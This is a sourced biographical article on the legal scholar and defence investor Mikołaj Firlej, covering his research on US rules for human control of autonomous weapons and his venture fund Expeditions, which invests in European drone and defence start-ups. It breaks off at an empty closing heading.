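# Mikołaj Firlej: research on military AI, defence investing and public commentary

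## Who is Mikołaj Firlej, and how did he come to study military AI?

Mikołaj Firlej is a Polish legal scholar and investor. He wrote his law doctorate at the University of Oxford on how the US military regulates weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), then became a lecturer at the University of Surrey in England. He is also a general partner of Expeditions, a venture fund for young defence and dual-use companies, so he helps choose its investments and usually shares in its profits. *Mikolaj Firlej*, an undated profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, lists both jobs. The kind of rules he has studied determine what military AI an army may buy and field, so the kind of company he invests in may have to meet them.

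The US Department of Defense essentially defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Others draw the line elsewhere, and Bareis and Bächle write in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that it is often unclear which technologies the term covers and what they can do. The Lancet, a Russian drone that finds a target and crashes into it, may qualify. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) counts it among the AI weapons already used in combat, though the claim that AI does the targeting rests on reports.

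Human control is the policy that people should keep a significant level of judgment or control over an autonomous system. The word "significant" is hard to define. It might mean that a person approves every strike, that a person can call off an attack under way, or only that people tested the weapon thoroughly before anyone used it.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Software that recognises vehicles in a photograph can count cars at a junction or pick out tanks. Much military AI comes from civilian research. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* surveys weapons, many of which rely on models and tools from this research, often without the researchers' knowledge.

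### Warsaw and the paper on Hayek

Most public information about Firlej's early career comes from Firlej himself, chiefly from his personal website, which he last updated on 10 March 2023. Firlej (2023), in *Bio*, writes that philosophy had been his passion since high school and that at university he found ways to connect it with specific legal problems. At the University of Warsaw he took the Inter-Faculty Individual Studies in the Humanities, a programme in which students put together their own course from several faculties. He gives no dates for it, but his publications help narrow them down. The earliest work that Firlej (2023) lists in *Research* is a paper on legal legitimacy from a philosophy conference in Toruń in June 2011. The next came out in 2012 in a Polish journal of legal philosophy, with the University of Warsaw as his affiliation.

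In that paper, *Prawo spontanicznego porządku* ("The law of spontaneous order", 2012), Firlej presented the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek as a theorist of regulation. A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises without design when many people pursue their own ends under shared general rules. Hayek's main example is the free market. The closest equivalent in law is English common law, which judges build up case by case. Hayek contrasted spontaneous order with a "made order", in which an organiser sets a goal and issues commands to reach it. He saw made order in socialism and in the overgrown welfare state.

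Hayek preferred spontaneous order because no single mind can hold all the facts that matter to a society. He called the belief that one can the "synoptic delusion". A legislator who plans in detail therefore lacks most of the relevant facts. The legislator's useful role is to uphold rules that are general, abstract and mostly negative (do not steal, do not kill), and leave people to act on what they know about their own circumstances. Hayek therefore distinguished law, which grows out of human practice and which lawmakers find more than they invent, from legislation, which somebody makes on purpose.

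Firlej discussed the objections at length. A totalitarian state can also write its laws in general terms, so generality alone protects nobody. The economist Frank Daumann had pointed out that a general rule, such as a curfew for the whole population, may restrict everyone's freedom equally and still pass Hayek's test. The legal scholar John Hasnas had argued that Hayek was wrong to treat all law that no legislator enacted as a law of liberty, since much law lies somewhere between legislation and the law of liberty. Behavioural economics had also given planners a new argument. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler held that people predictably misjudge their own interests, which seems to justify some gentle steering by the state. Firlej answered with Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman's argument that the regulator cannot know the particular circumstances in which people choose, and that each intervention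 encourages the next. He also objected that paternalist schemes ignore changes already under way in the society they are meant to improve.

He was sympathetic to the idea but had reservations. He wrote that abstract law may well widen social inequality, and that people accept this in return for freedom. He also doubted that the idea would transfer easily to Poland, which had a different legal culture and remnants of the communist system. Still, he thought a move away from "hard" legal positivism (roughly, the view that law is whatever the legislator validly lays down) and from detailed regulation of every sphere of life deserved particular attention.

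Anyone writing rules for a machine that will act on its own in battle faces a question that also arises in this paper, which is how much a rule-maker should try to specify in advance, given how little anyone can foresee. It would be a stretch to find a theory of weapons regulation in the paper, though. An army is a very clear case of a made order, and Hayek, as Firlej reported him, allowed an exception for war, when a society may justifiably turn itself into an organisation to defend itself. In 2023 Firlej's website still listed "Spontaneous Order and Complex Systems" among his research themes, alongside AI safety and defence technology.

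### Oxford, two governments and some private firms

After Warsaw, he took a Master of Public Policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, a school for future officials, in the class of 2015. He also mentions socio-legal studies (the study of law as a social institution) at Oxford, but gives no year. A longer first-person biography on the directory site AI Ecosystem, *Mikolaj Firlej Leader*, credits him with three master's degrees besides the doctorate. These could be one from Warsaw and two from Oxford, but he does not list them.

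Firlej says that he worked for the offices of the Polish and British prime ministers, but does not say when. Firlej (2023), in *Policy*, describes two projects, neither of which concerned weapons. In 2014 and 2015 he took part in the legislative effort to create a state-backed scholarship for Polish students at the best foreign universities. He also co-produced the first Civil Service Effectiveness Report, a joint project of Britain's Cabinet Office and its Department for International Development. The report measured how well different countries' civil services perform and later became the International Civil Service Effectiveness Index. According to his biography on AI Ecosystem, he worked for the two governments as "a security analyst and policy advisor", but he does not say in which country or when he worked on security.

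He gives even less detail about his private-sector jobs before Expeditions, mentioning a US investment firm, a Swiss wealth-management software company and a global software development agency without naming them. He says that in 2016 he began investing in "deep tech", meaning companies built on new science or engineering.

By then he was writing about technology and politics for general readers. In May 2016 the World Economic Forum published *How to be a leader in the digital age*, an article he wrote with Artur Kluz, a lawyer and venture investor. The Forum introduced Firlej only by his public policy degree. On 25 October the Blavatnik School of Government published his blog post *Three ways in which technology is shaping the 2016 U.S. presidential campaign*, with an author's note describing him as a doctoral candidate in Oxford's Faculty of Law.

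### The Centre for Technology and Global Affairs

Kluz was also the founding donor of Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, a research centre within the Department of Politics and International Relations that studied how new technologies affect states and their relations. Firlej helped set it up, but accounts of how large a part he played differ, even among his own biographies. In one, he says he "helped to establish" the Centre, coordinated its development activities and supported its AI research programme as a research affiliate. In another, he says he came up with the idea and played "a critical role" in its establishment. AI Ecosystem lists him as a co-founder.

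Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations gave a different account in its launch announcement, which attributed the impetus for the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs largely to Kluz's donation. The Centre itself credited Kluz with the "founding vision" as well as the core funding. In *Building Bridges between Technology and the Future of Global Affairs*, Kluz writes that he chose Oxford as the location.

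These accounts can all be partly true. Universities tend to thank the donor, and a graduate student who had recently written an article with that donor could easily have suggested the project or introduced the donor to the university. But the claim that the idea was Firlej's relies on his own account, and "helped to establish" is the version most consistent with Oxford's.

The Centre did bring him close to his eventual subject. He recalls an applied AI workshop there with people from IBM, the European Commission and Palantir, a US data-analysis company with large military contracts. *All Pages*, an index of the Centre's website, lists workshops on applied AI and items called "Artificial Intelligence in Weapons" and "Regulating Autonomous Weapons: The Role of Timing". The index gives no authors for those two items, so they are evidence of what people at the Centre discussed, but not of what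 Firlej wrote.

Firlej also reports that he represented Oxford at the United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, where states discuss whether and how to regulate them. Universities attend as observers, so he could not vote. He also wrote an analysis for the Royal Military College of Canada and the Canadian government on the use of armed drones by non-state groups.

### The doctorate

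Firlej says only that his interest in AI and autonomous systems developed gradually, from both the policy and the industry side. His list of publications fits this account. His press articles from 2016 are about leadership, foreign affairs and elections. In 2019 he contributed to two reports by the Polish Economic Institute, a public research body in Warsaw. One was a set of digital scenarios for Poland, and the other was a collection on the European common market, for which he wrote the chapter on AI. The first listed titles on human control of autonomous systems date from 2020.

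His thesis was titled "The Problematisation of Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to his biography on AI Ecosystem. In social theory, "problematisation" is the process by which people come to treat something as a problem that needs a response. The title suggests that the thesis is more about how officials came to see autonomy in weapons as something they had to regulate, and how they understood it, than about arguing for or against a ban. None of his biographies includes his supervisor's name or the year of the award, but he was a candidate in October 2016 and held the degree by March 2023.

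Sources also differ on the subject of the thesis. Firlej describes it as the emerging regulatory standards for "AI-augmented and autonomous weapon systems in the US Air Force". The RUSI profile uses nearly the same wording but names the US Department of Defense instead. The Air Force is part of the Department of Defense, so both may describe the same research, perhaps a study of how department-wide policy was applied in the Air Force. A related book chapter fits the broader description. Firlej lists it as "The Problematisation of Human Control over Lethal Autonomous Weapons", with the US Department of Defense as the case study. (The University of Surrey's repository, where the entry is Firlej (2022), in *The problematisation of human control over lethal autonomous weapons*, has "Department of State" instead. This must be a slip, since the entry's keywords refer to Department of Defense policy.)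 But the chapter may be broader or narrower than the thesis behind it, so it doesn't settle the question.

### Surrey

By March 2023 Firlej was working at the University of Surrey, in both its Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence and its law school. He described his main topic there as putting into practice "the emerging legal principle of meaningful human control", which means working out what human control requires of the people who build and use a system. He had already published on the regulation of such control. By his own account, he also directed the university's Law and Technology Hub, which studied security threats in AI and legal ways to reduce them. He kept an affiliation with Oxford's Faculty of Law.

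Firlej can be confused with Mikołaj Barczentewicz, another legal scholar. *Mikołaj Barczentewicz*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, describes him as the Hub's research director and a research associate of the same Oxford centre. "Director" and "research director" may well have been two posts.

It is unclear whether Firlej still teaches at Surrey. RUSI lists him as a lecturer there, equivalent to an assistant professor, but gives no date. His biography on AI Ecosystem says that he has "taught at the University of Surrey on AI Law and Regulation", which could describe a current or former post. The web address of his Surrey profile leads to the university's *Surrey Law School*, an undated general introduction that does not mention him. This is weak evidence that he has left, because universities often rearrange their websites.

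## What did his research find about human control of autonomous weapons?

The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), Firlej and Araz Taeihagh, a public policy scholar at the National University of Singapore, examined how officials had turned this requirement into detailed rules and found that it required less than it seemed to. Nobody had defined the appropriate level, and in an emergency the department could waive nearly everything except a legal check.

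They studied human control because they thought the debate about autonomy was stuck on definitions. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy means even in a person, and machines don't divide neatly into autonomous and automated ones. A weapon can also be autonomous in one function and not in another. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person chooses its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, picks out targets with motion detectors but does not move or fire by itself. Calling either weapon "autonomous" does little to help a regulator decide where to step in. Asking what the person still does is more useful, because this shows whether a rule should bind the designer or the operator.

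This approach still needs some definitions, because Directive 3000.09 applies only to what counts as a weapon system. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike should count as an autonomous weapon, even though the drone it commands is a separate machine. If officials apply the term only to drones and munitions, a rule about human judgment could fail to cover the software that makes the decision.

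### Reading the rules from the top down

Firlej and Taeihagh started with the general policy and worked down to the rules that officials wrote to make it usable. They call writing these rules operationalisation and distinguish it from implementation, which is what soldiers and officials then do in practice. Their military sources were public documents from 2012 to 2018, including the directive and its annexes, an Army manual on targeting, the department's procedures for acquiring new capabilities, and reports by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

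Critics of top-down analysis object that it assumes policymakers at the centre set clear goals and control what happens next. Firlej and Taeihagh replied that they were studying how the government understood human control, not whether its measures worked. That is a fair defence, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the paper. Some military rules, including rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force), are classified and may describe operators' tasks in much more detail. Firlej and Taeihagh acknowledged this and called for empirical studies of how people respond to the rules.

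Firlej's research compared autonomous weapons with self-driving vehicles because the two departments in charge had taken opposite positions. The Department of Defense wanted more autonomy but wrote a human role into its policy. In its 2018 guidance, the Department of Transportation stopped assuming that a vehicle would have a human driver.

### Direct control and control by design

Firlej and Taeihagh used this comparison to build a typology of human control. Direct control is a person's ability to operate a system or override it while it is running. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a person's command, and "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself but a person can override it. They call the military version of this override a "finger on the button" and treat it as insurance in case something goes wrong. A remote operator can be in or on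 the loop, depending on how much they do.

Control by design, which they also call indirect control, means establishing trust in a system before it is used, through design, testing and legal review. By trust they mainly mean confidence that the system is reliable and predictable. A soldier can have this confidence without knowing how the machine works, much as most people trust a lift. Control by design also includes ethical rules that developers program in advance, such as how a car should behave when it cannot avoid a crash, though regulators had barely begun to deal with such rules.

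Control by design needs rules for how to measure, test and certify a system, particularly when it fails, while direct control needs rules for what qualifications an operator must have, how the override works and what communication link it depends on. Firlej and Taeihagh recommended technical standards for both, and thought the main standards bodies had given direct control less attention.

US delegates argued to the United Nations' expert group on autonomous weapons that a person with direct control may still exercise very little judgment, as when an operator reflexively presses a button to approve each strike a machine recommends. Partly for this reason, the US government prefers "judgment" to "control", which it considers too restrictive. Firlej discussed the distinction between control and judgment in a separate essay in 2020.

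### Weapon A and Weapon B

Firlej and Taeihagh use two imaginary weapons to show that the typology is hard to apply. A person helps set the terms on which Weapon A selects and engages targets, but the weapon picks the specific target, and after that nobody can overrule it. The human is out of the loop, so any control has to come from what people did beforehand. Weapon B works the same way, except that its operator has a very short time in which she can veto the attack. She is formally on the loop, but it is much less clear that she controls the weapon.

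Suppose weapon B is fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon in a fast and disorderly battle, and B responds badly by attacking beyond the targets first selected. The enemy weapon will stop only when it has destroyed its opponent. B's operator has a right, and perhaps a duty, to call B off, but she may then lose the fight. The paper leaves open which legal, ethical and technical criteria she should apply, but argues that somebody needs to write guidelines before she is in that position.

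Giving her more time would only partly help. Research cited in the paper shows that people often over- or underestimate what machines can do, and that they tend to accept a machine's decision even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. People who hand a task to a machine may also get worse at doing it themselves. An operator with two seconds, no guidance and little recent practice may have a veto but no real ability to use it, in which case B differs very little from A.

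### What the directive left open

Firlej and Taeihagh read the 2012 directive as providing for both kinds of control. The procedures on the design side were weapons review and technical testing. In a weapons review, military lawyers check before a weapon is fielded that an army can use it in line with the laws of armed conflict. They ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it inherently causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. None of these questions covers whether a person can supervise or stop the weapon, though a reviewer can attach conditions that then go into training or the rules of engagement.

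On the technical side, testers cannot try every input to a system that learns from new data, and the system may behave differently after they approve it. The Defense Science Board had called conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". So a weapon could pass every available test and still leave its operators unsure what it would do.

For direct control, Firlej and Taeihagh relied on a clause requiring a weapon to complete its attack within a timeframe consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or seek further human input. They found no guidance on when or how an operator should override the weapon. They may also have read too much into the clause, because it governs how the weapon must behave, and a weapon that aborted its own attack would comply without human intervention.

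The directive let senior officials ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive requirements for autonomous weapons in cases of "urgent military operational need", a term it did not define. Firlej and Taeihagh took the waiver to cover both testing and the override, but not the legal review of weapons. On their reading, that review was the only design requirement that was binding in every case. They also note that lawyers depend heavily on test results to judge how a weapon will behave, so the review would be weaker if testing were waived in an emergency.

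The campaign group Human Rights Watch describes the waiver more narrowly, as covering the extra reviews by senior officials that some autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. If the waiver removes only these senior reviews, the department's ordinary testing rules still apply, and it is too strong to call weapons review the only binding check. There may also have been nothing to waive for years, which a study based only on the rules would not show. Human Rights Watch cites a Department of Defense spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review.

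US state rules on self-driving cars seem less demanding than the military policy. Some states, such as New Jersey, had no rule on whether a self-driving car needed a human driver. Illinois and Connecticut required a driver who was ready to take over, but did not specify which tasks the driver had to perform or when. The weapons rules had much the same gap. Florida and Arizona required no driver. California let companies do without a driver in the car if remote operators monitored it and could take over. Firlej and Taeihagh thought this was similar to US weapons policy because it combined design requirements with an override as a last resort. Most legislators were interested in safety and treated the driver as a temporary backup. Their rules had no equivalent of the military's requirement to design for human judgment.

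Firlej continued his analysis of the US policy in a book chapter on the problematisation of human control, part of a Routledge series on the law of emerging technologies. The University of Surrey dates the chapter to 2022, while the index ScienceGate lists it under 2021, at 23 pages. The abstract on ScienceGate, which argues that autonomous weapons cannot be morally or legally responsible for what they do, appears to belong to another work, by the philosopher Peter Asaro.

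### What survived the 2023 revision

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive on 25 January 2023. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch found that the department still had not explained what level is appropriate or who decides. It also keeps the waiver, now for "urgent military need". These two findings of the 2020 paper therefore still hold, though it remains unclear how far the waiver reaches.

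The rules on design changed more. A weapon must now keep its attacks within an intended geographic area as well as an intended time frame. Officials must also review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. This partly addresses the concern about software that changes after testing, although it would work better for a planned update than for a weapon that learns during a battle. Human Rights Watch also noticed weaker wording on testing, which once had to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they are.

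The drafters removed the word "control" in several places. An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The new directive still provides for direct control, because it includes the department's AI principles, among them the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The finding that the directive normally requires both control by design and direct control by an operator has held up worst. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, denies that it ever required a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains appropriate judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who is accountable for it. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target when communications are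 down. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz considers the human judgment sufficient in this case, although the missile is almost identical to Weapon A.

His reading is credible because he helped write the text, but it is still one former official's explanation. He also concedes that senior defence leaders sometimes talk as if the policy required a human in the loop. If these leaders can misread their own policy, the lack of a definition is a practical problem as well as a scholarly one.

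### The argument in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year to keep up with AI. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force (Gallego, 2026). Both concerns are close to the weaknesses that Firlej and Taeihagh had identified. In the same month Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending. A new version could change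 any of the findings that still held after 2023.

Two military authors had meanwhile proposed ways to fill the gap. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that people are always in control of lethal autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He thinks the debate focuses too much on the last moments of a strike, and that the department lacks guidance for commanders deciding whether to launch. He would train and certify the people who plan for and use these weapons, set conditions that a commander must meet before launching, restrict targets and situations with a checklist for each mission, and require an investigation when something goes wrong. He points out that armies have long used mines, which kill without anyone supervising them.

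In Firlej and Taeihagh's terms, nearly all of this happens before the weapon starts to act. But their typology doesn't easily cover one part of it, a commander's decision to send a tested weapon into, say, one valley for one hour. That decision falls between control by design, which is mostly about whether a type of weapon is trustworthy, and direct control, which begins once the weapon is running. With Weapon A, it may be the most important control anyone has.

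The word "always" is harder to defend. If designing and launching a weapon is enough to control it, then every weapon is under control, even one that attacks the wrong people, and the idea of control can't distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. People can control a weapon in advance only as far as they can predict what it will do, and the 2020 paper gives good reasons to doubt that they can predict what systems that learn will do. Deveraux's own checklist and certification make more sense if control comes in degrees and a commander can have too little of it.

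Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also wants to get rid of the loop, but would replace it with a standard of meaningful human control. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. His example is a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only keeping a distance. He adds that the loop sets no minimum for how much a person must contribute and leaves out what people do before the machine acts.

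These objections somewhat weaken the account given by Firlej and Taeihagh, who define direct control in these terms. Control by design addresses the objection about earlier human involvement, but it doesn't supply the missing minimum. Weapon B shows why one is needed, since its operator is on the loop whether she has two seconds or two minutes. Firlej and Taeihagh recognised the problem in 2020, but their categories can't be used to determine how much time is enough.

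DiNapoli thinks the department already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed way. Horowitz says the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies more supervision than even many existing guided weapons receive. This disagreement is partly about words, since DiNapoli would let people establish control by various means and at different stages, which doesn't necessarily require watching the weapon until it hits. But weapons like Weapon A remain in dispute. Horowitz and Deveraux would accept such a weapon if the decisions beforehand were sound, while Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit any weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. Firlej's later work at Surrey on meaningful human control uses vocabulary closer to DiNapoli's, but the 2020 paper sets no threshold for deciding whether Weapon A is acceptable.

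## What does he do as a defence investor?

As a general partner of Expeditions, Firlej raises money from outside investors and decides with his co-founder Stanisław Kastory which young companies to put it into. These investors, called limited partners, commit their money for years and normally have no say in individual deals. The fund buys a minority stake in each start-up. Most start-ups fail or stay small, so a venture fund depends on the few that grow enough to be bought by another company or listed on a stock exchange.

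Laoun (2025) reports in *Warsaw-based VC firm Expeditions raises €100M Fund II* that Expeditions backs early-stage companies, from pre-seed to Series A, with between €250,000 and €5 million per investment. A pre-seed company may be little more than its founders and a prototype, while a company at Series A usually has a product and some customers.

### From a family office to a fund

Expeditions began as the venture capital side of the Firlej Kastory family office and became a separate firm in 2021, according to Dealroom's *Expeditions Fund*, an undated profile on a company database. A family office is a private firm that manages the wealth of one family or a few. The profile's wording is promotional and may well be the firm's own, but it fits with Impact CEE's *Meet our speaker*, an undated conference biography of Kastory. According to the biography, he and Firlej ran the family office for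 a small group of private investors, mostly by putting their money into leading venture funds. Firlej has therefore also chosen fund managers as an investor.

That biography lists defence among several fields, alongside cybersecurity, quantum computing and AI safety. Głowacka (2026), in *Fundusz VC Expeditions II zebrał dwa razy więcej niż zakładano*, describes the first fund simply as an investor in technology start-ups. By July 2026 Firlej was talking about "defence-first companies", telling Lunden (2026), in *Expeditions closes its latest fund at €197M, smashing through its original target*, that the biggest change between his two funds was that institutions had become willing to back them. Lunden writes for Resilience Media, a defence-technology outlet that partners at Expeditions support with their own money. She discloses this and says it does not affect which stories the outlet picks.

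The first fund invested in 40 companies, by her count. Expeditions says the fund ranks in the top 0.01% of venture funds worldwide, citing figures from Cambridge Associates, a firm that compiles investment returns. The fund started in 2021 and has probably sold few of its shares yet, so much of the gain may still be on paper.

### Raising €197 million

Firlej originally meant to cap the second fund at €75 million. In September 2025 the Polish Development Fund, a state-owned investment group, put in €30 million. This brought the total to €100 million, according to *First PFR Deep Tech investment* (2025) by PFR Ventures, the group's arm for investing in venture funds. PFR Ventures expected Expeditions to reach €150 million by the end of the year, and Firlej was still working towards that figure in October.

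The fund missed the deadline but ended up larger. In March 2026 it got €31 million from a joint programme of the European Investment Fund, which is part of the EU's investment bank, and the Polish state development bank BGK (European Investment Fund, *EIF and BGK sign €85 million for three VC funds*, 2026). BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, followed in June. Lunden (2026), in *BAE puts €50M into Lakestar and Expeditions to back defence tech startups*, reports that BAE committed €25 million each to Expeditions and another venture firm, Lakestar. BAE's own announcement, *UK's largest defence company making landmark investment to back European start-ups* (2026), is ambiguous about whether the two firms had to share €25 million. On 7 July Stanciuc (2026), in *BAE-backed Expeditions raises €197M fund for European defence startups*, gave the fund's final size as €197 million, and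 the NATO Innovation Fund (2026), another backer, confirmed it six days later.

Much of the money is public. The €61 million from the Polish Development Fund, BGK and the European Investment Fund is nearly a third of the total. The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund financed by NATO member states, also invested but did not give an amount in its announcements. Firlej told Lunden that about half the money came from foundations, large companies and organisations with government ties, and the rest from private individuals. The NATO Innovation Fund says the backers include early executives of Skype, Wise, Bolt and Snowflake.

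PFR Ventures expected the fund to back about 30 companies, but the plan in July 2026 was for up to 40. Firlej said he would keep at least half the fund for further investments, of up to €20 million each, in companies it already partly owned. If the fund backs 40 companies, first investments would average less than €2.5 million. He thought there were still opportunities to invest in very young defence companies, but that they were "less obvious than, say, two years ago".

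### Why the backers came in

The Polish backers talked about their own economy at least as much as about defence. Mikołaj Raczyński, a vice-president of the Polish Development Fund, stressed that the founders were Polish and said that rising defence spending across Europe gave Poland a chance to develop its own innovation. Aleksander Mokrzycki, a colleague at PFR Ventures, later said that investors directly connected Europe's need to rearm with the business potential of new technology. Marjut Falkstedt, who heads the European Investment Fund, wanted to help Polish venture funds reach a more competitive size.

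Patrick Schneider-Sikorsky of the NATO Innovation Fund said that Europe has plenty of ideas but lacks "smart capital with the conviction to scale them". A shortage of investors for larger, later rounds is more plausible than a general shortage of money, since European defence, security and resilience start-ups raised a record $8.7 billion in 2025, according to the NATO Innovation Fund and Dealroom. It would also explain why Firlej is holding back half his fund. The NATO Innovation Fund described Expeditions as betting that Europe would deploy its own advanced capabilities, "especially autonomous systems", within two years.

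BAE's investment in Expeditions was its first in a venture fund, according to Lunden. David Ewing, BAE's head of technology commercialisation, said that Expeditions could help turn early inventions into equipment that armed forces use. Lunden adds that large contractors often take such stakes to find technology for partnerships or takeovers. BAE could therefore end up buying from, acquiring or competing with the companies it is helping to finance.

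### What the companies make

In 2025, Expeditions and two other funds, HCVC and Vsquared Ventures, invested €5.57 million in Lendurai, a Tallinn start-up building drones that find their way without satellite navigation or a radio link. Ellex, the investors' law firm, confirms this in *Expeditions Fund, HCVC, and Vsquared Ventures invest in Lendurai*. Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Jamming cuts the pilot's link. According to The Baltic Times' *Lendurai raises €5.57m to build tactical autonomous UAVs for GPS-denied operations* (2025), which reads like a company press release, up to 70% of these drones fail in the field, mostly because of jamming.

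Lendurai fits drones with a computer that works out their position from camera images and plans a route, as its chief executive, Siim Maivel, explained in Resilience Media's *Estonian Drone startup Lendurai on operating in denied environments* (2025). He wants each drone to need one operator instead of the usual four, and two days of training instead of six weeks. He also said that his products had already been used in combat, and that soldiers in Ukraine now used drones much more against trenches and infantry than against vehicles. Firlej said he invested because buyers often have to choose between a cheap drone and a good one, while Lendurai offered advanced computer vision at a fraction of the market price.

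These descriptions don't show that the drone chooses its own targets, so it may not be an autonomous weapon. But it can carry different payloads, and if one of these is a warhead, losing the radio link affects human control as well as navigation, because the operator can no longer call the drone off. Firlej and Taeihagh made the same point in general terms in 2020, when they included the communication link among the aspects of direct control that need rules.

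Expeditions made a similar investment on 2 December 2026, as the only investor in a €3.2 million round for the French start-up Zero Industries. The Recursive's *Zero Industries Raises €3.2M for Drone Navigation* (2026) says the company's product, Helios, calculates a drone's position from camera images and onboard sensors, without sending out signals that might reveal the drone. Without such a system, a second operator may have to track the drone by comparing its video with a map. Zero Industries sells Helios to drone manufacturers and armed forces, either with its own hardware or as software alone. Helios still needs GPS at take-off, but the company hopes to change that in early 2027. Lendurai and Zero Industries are solving much the same problem, so Expeditions may have backed two competitors.

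Project Q, a German company, makes software that connects military equipment. Expeditions joined its €7.5 million seed round in July 2025 (Doll, 2025, *Project Q secures €7.5 million*). A year later Expeditions led a €15 million round, which the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT joined (Page, 2026, *Expeditions leads €15M bet on European defence software startup Project Q*). Project Q's open-source platform, Hydris, links sensors, unmanned systems and the software commanders use to direct their forces (Vestbee, 2026, *Defence software startup Project Q raises €15M Series A led by Expeditions*). This is close to the kind of software that Bondar and Mande want to treat as an autonomous weapon. Their test would depend on whether Hydris also assigns targets and decides when to strike, and the published descriptions mention only connecting and coordinating.

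Other companies in the portfolio are more clearly weapons makers. Private Equity Wire lists Cambridge Aerospace, a British maker of missile interceptors; Frankenburg Technologies, an Estonian producer of guided missiles; and UForce, a developer of autonomous defence systems with Ukrainian founders. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm that advised Expeditions, confirms its client's investment in Orqa, which makes first-person-view drones. Expeditions also took part in the €10.25 million seed round of Alpine Eagle, a Munich company that works on defence against drones, according to Defence Industry Europe's *German startup Alpine Eagle secures EUR 10 million*.

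### His case for European defence

Firlej made his case at greatest length in an on-stage interview at the Resilience Conference, which Biggs (2025) reported that October in *Expeditions Announces Lead Up to 150 Million Euro Fund To Support Defence*. He called Warsaw "the capital of the free world" and argued that people feel more urgency the closer they are to the enemy. Western funds used to be based in London and invest in teams in Eastern Europe. He wanted to reverse this by raising a fund in the east and investing across the rest of the continent. He hoped both to make good returns and to help deter an attack on Europe.

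He thought European defence technology was about five years behind the American sector, which he dated to between 2016 and 2018. He saw the delay as an opportunity, partly because the large contractors had generally failed to adapt. His example of what a smaller company can do was WB Electronics, a Polish firm that spent years supplying the big state-owned contractor, then won direct contracts and became a major contractor itself. He also thought Europe rarely brought former intelligence and special forces officers together with AI engineers who had never worked on defence. Expeditions was trying to introduce the two groups and, in some cases, to start companies with them.

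He was less keen on the term "dual use". He said that founders with a civilian product often turn to military customers because defence has become fashionable, and that this is often bad for their business. Yet in the PFR Ventures announcement a month earlier he had said that Poland could become a centre for dual-use technology, and he said almost the same in March 2026, when the European Investment Fund and BGK invested. The two views are compatible, since he objected to companies that add a military use as an afterthought. But the Polish Development Fund's money came from a programme for technology with dual-use potential, which gave him a good reason to use the term in the PFR Ventures announcement.

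His statements at the final close were more about speed. "For too long, Europe mistook stability for permanence and restraint for strength," he said, and he wanted to back founders who could deploy products at scale "in weeks or months, not years". By restraint he seems to have meant low defence spending, since he went on to blame years of underinvestment. He told Lunden that the first wave of investment had rebuilt Europe's stock of drones, loitering munitions and air defences, and that the next would be more about supply chains and gaps in what European forces can do. Expeditions had identified ten such gaps, including intelligence and surveillance, combining data from different sources, and "deterrence by punishment", which means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate.

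In his quoted remarks from the interview and the fund announcements, Firlej doesn't mention human control, the laws of war or any limit on what weapons should do. He said in the interview that he moved into defence partly out of curiosity about how armies apply AI in weapons. Biggs, not Firlej, brought up his doctorate on regulating them. Regulation comes up once, as a credential, in Resilience Media's *Warsaw-Based VC Expeditions on Track to Raise €150 Million for Fund II* (2025), which credits the firm's partners with having "shaped international regulation on autonomous weapons". If this refers to Firlej's time at the UN expert group, where he had no vote, "shaped" overstates his role.

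This doesn't show that he has lost interest in the subject, since fund announcements are short and mainly for investors, and Biggs quoted only parts of a longer conversation. The emphasis on speed is a more serious concern, because control by design requires testing and legal review, which take time. Firlej doesn't explain in these statements how a company could fit them into a few weeks.

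## What has he argued in public about technology and AI regulation?

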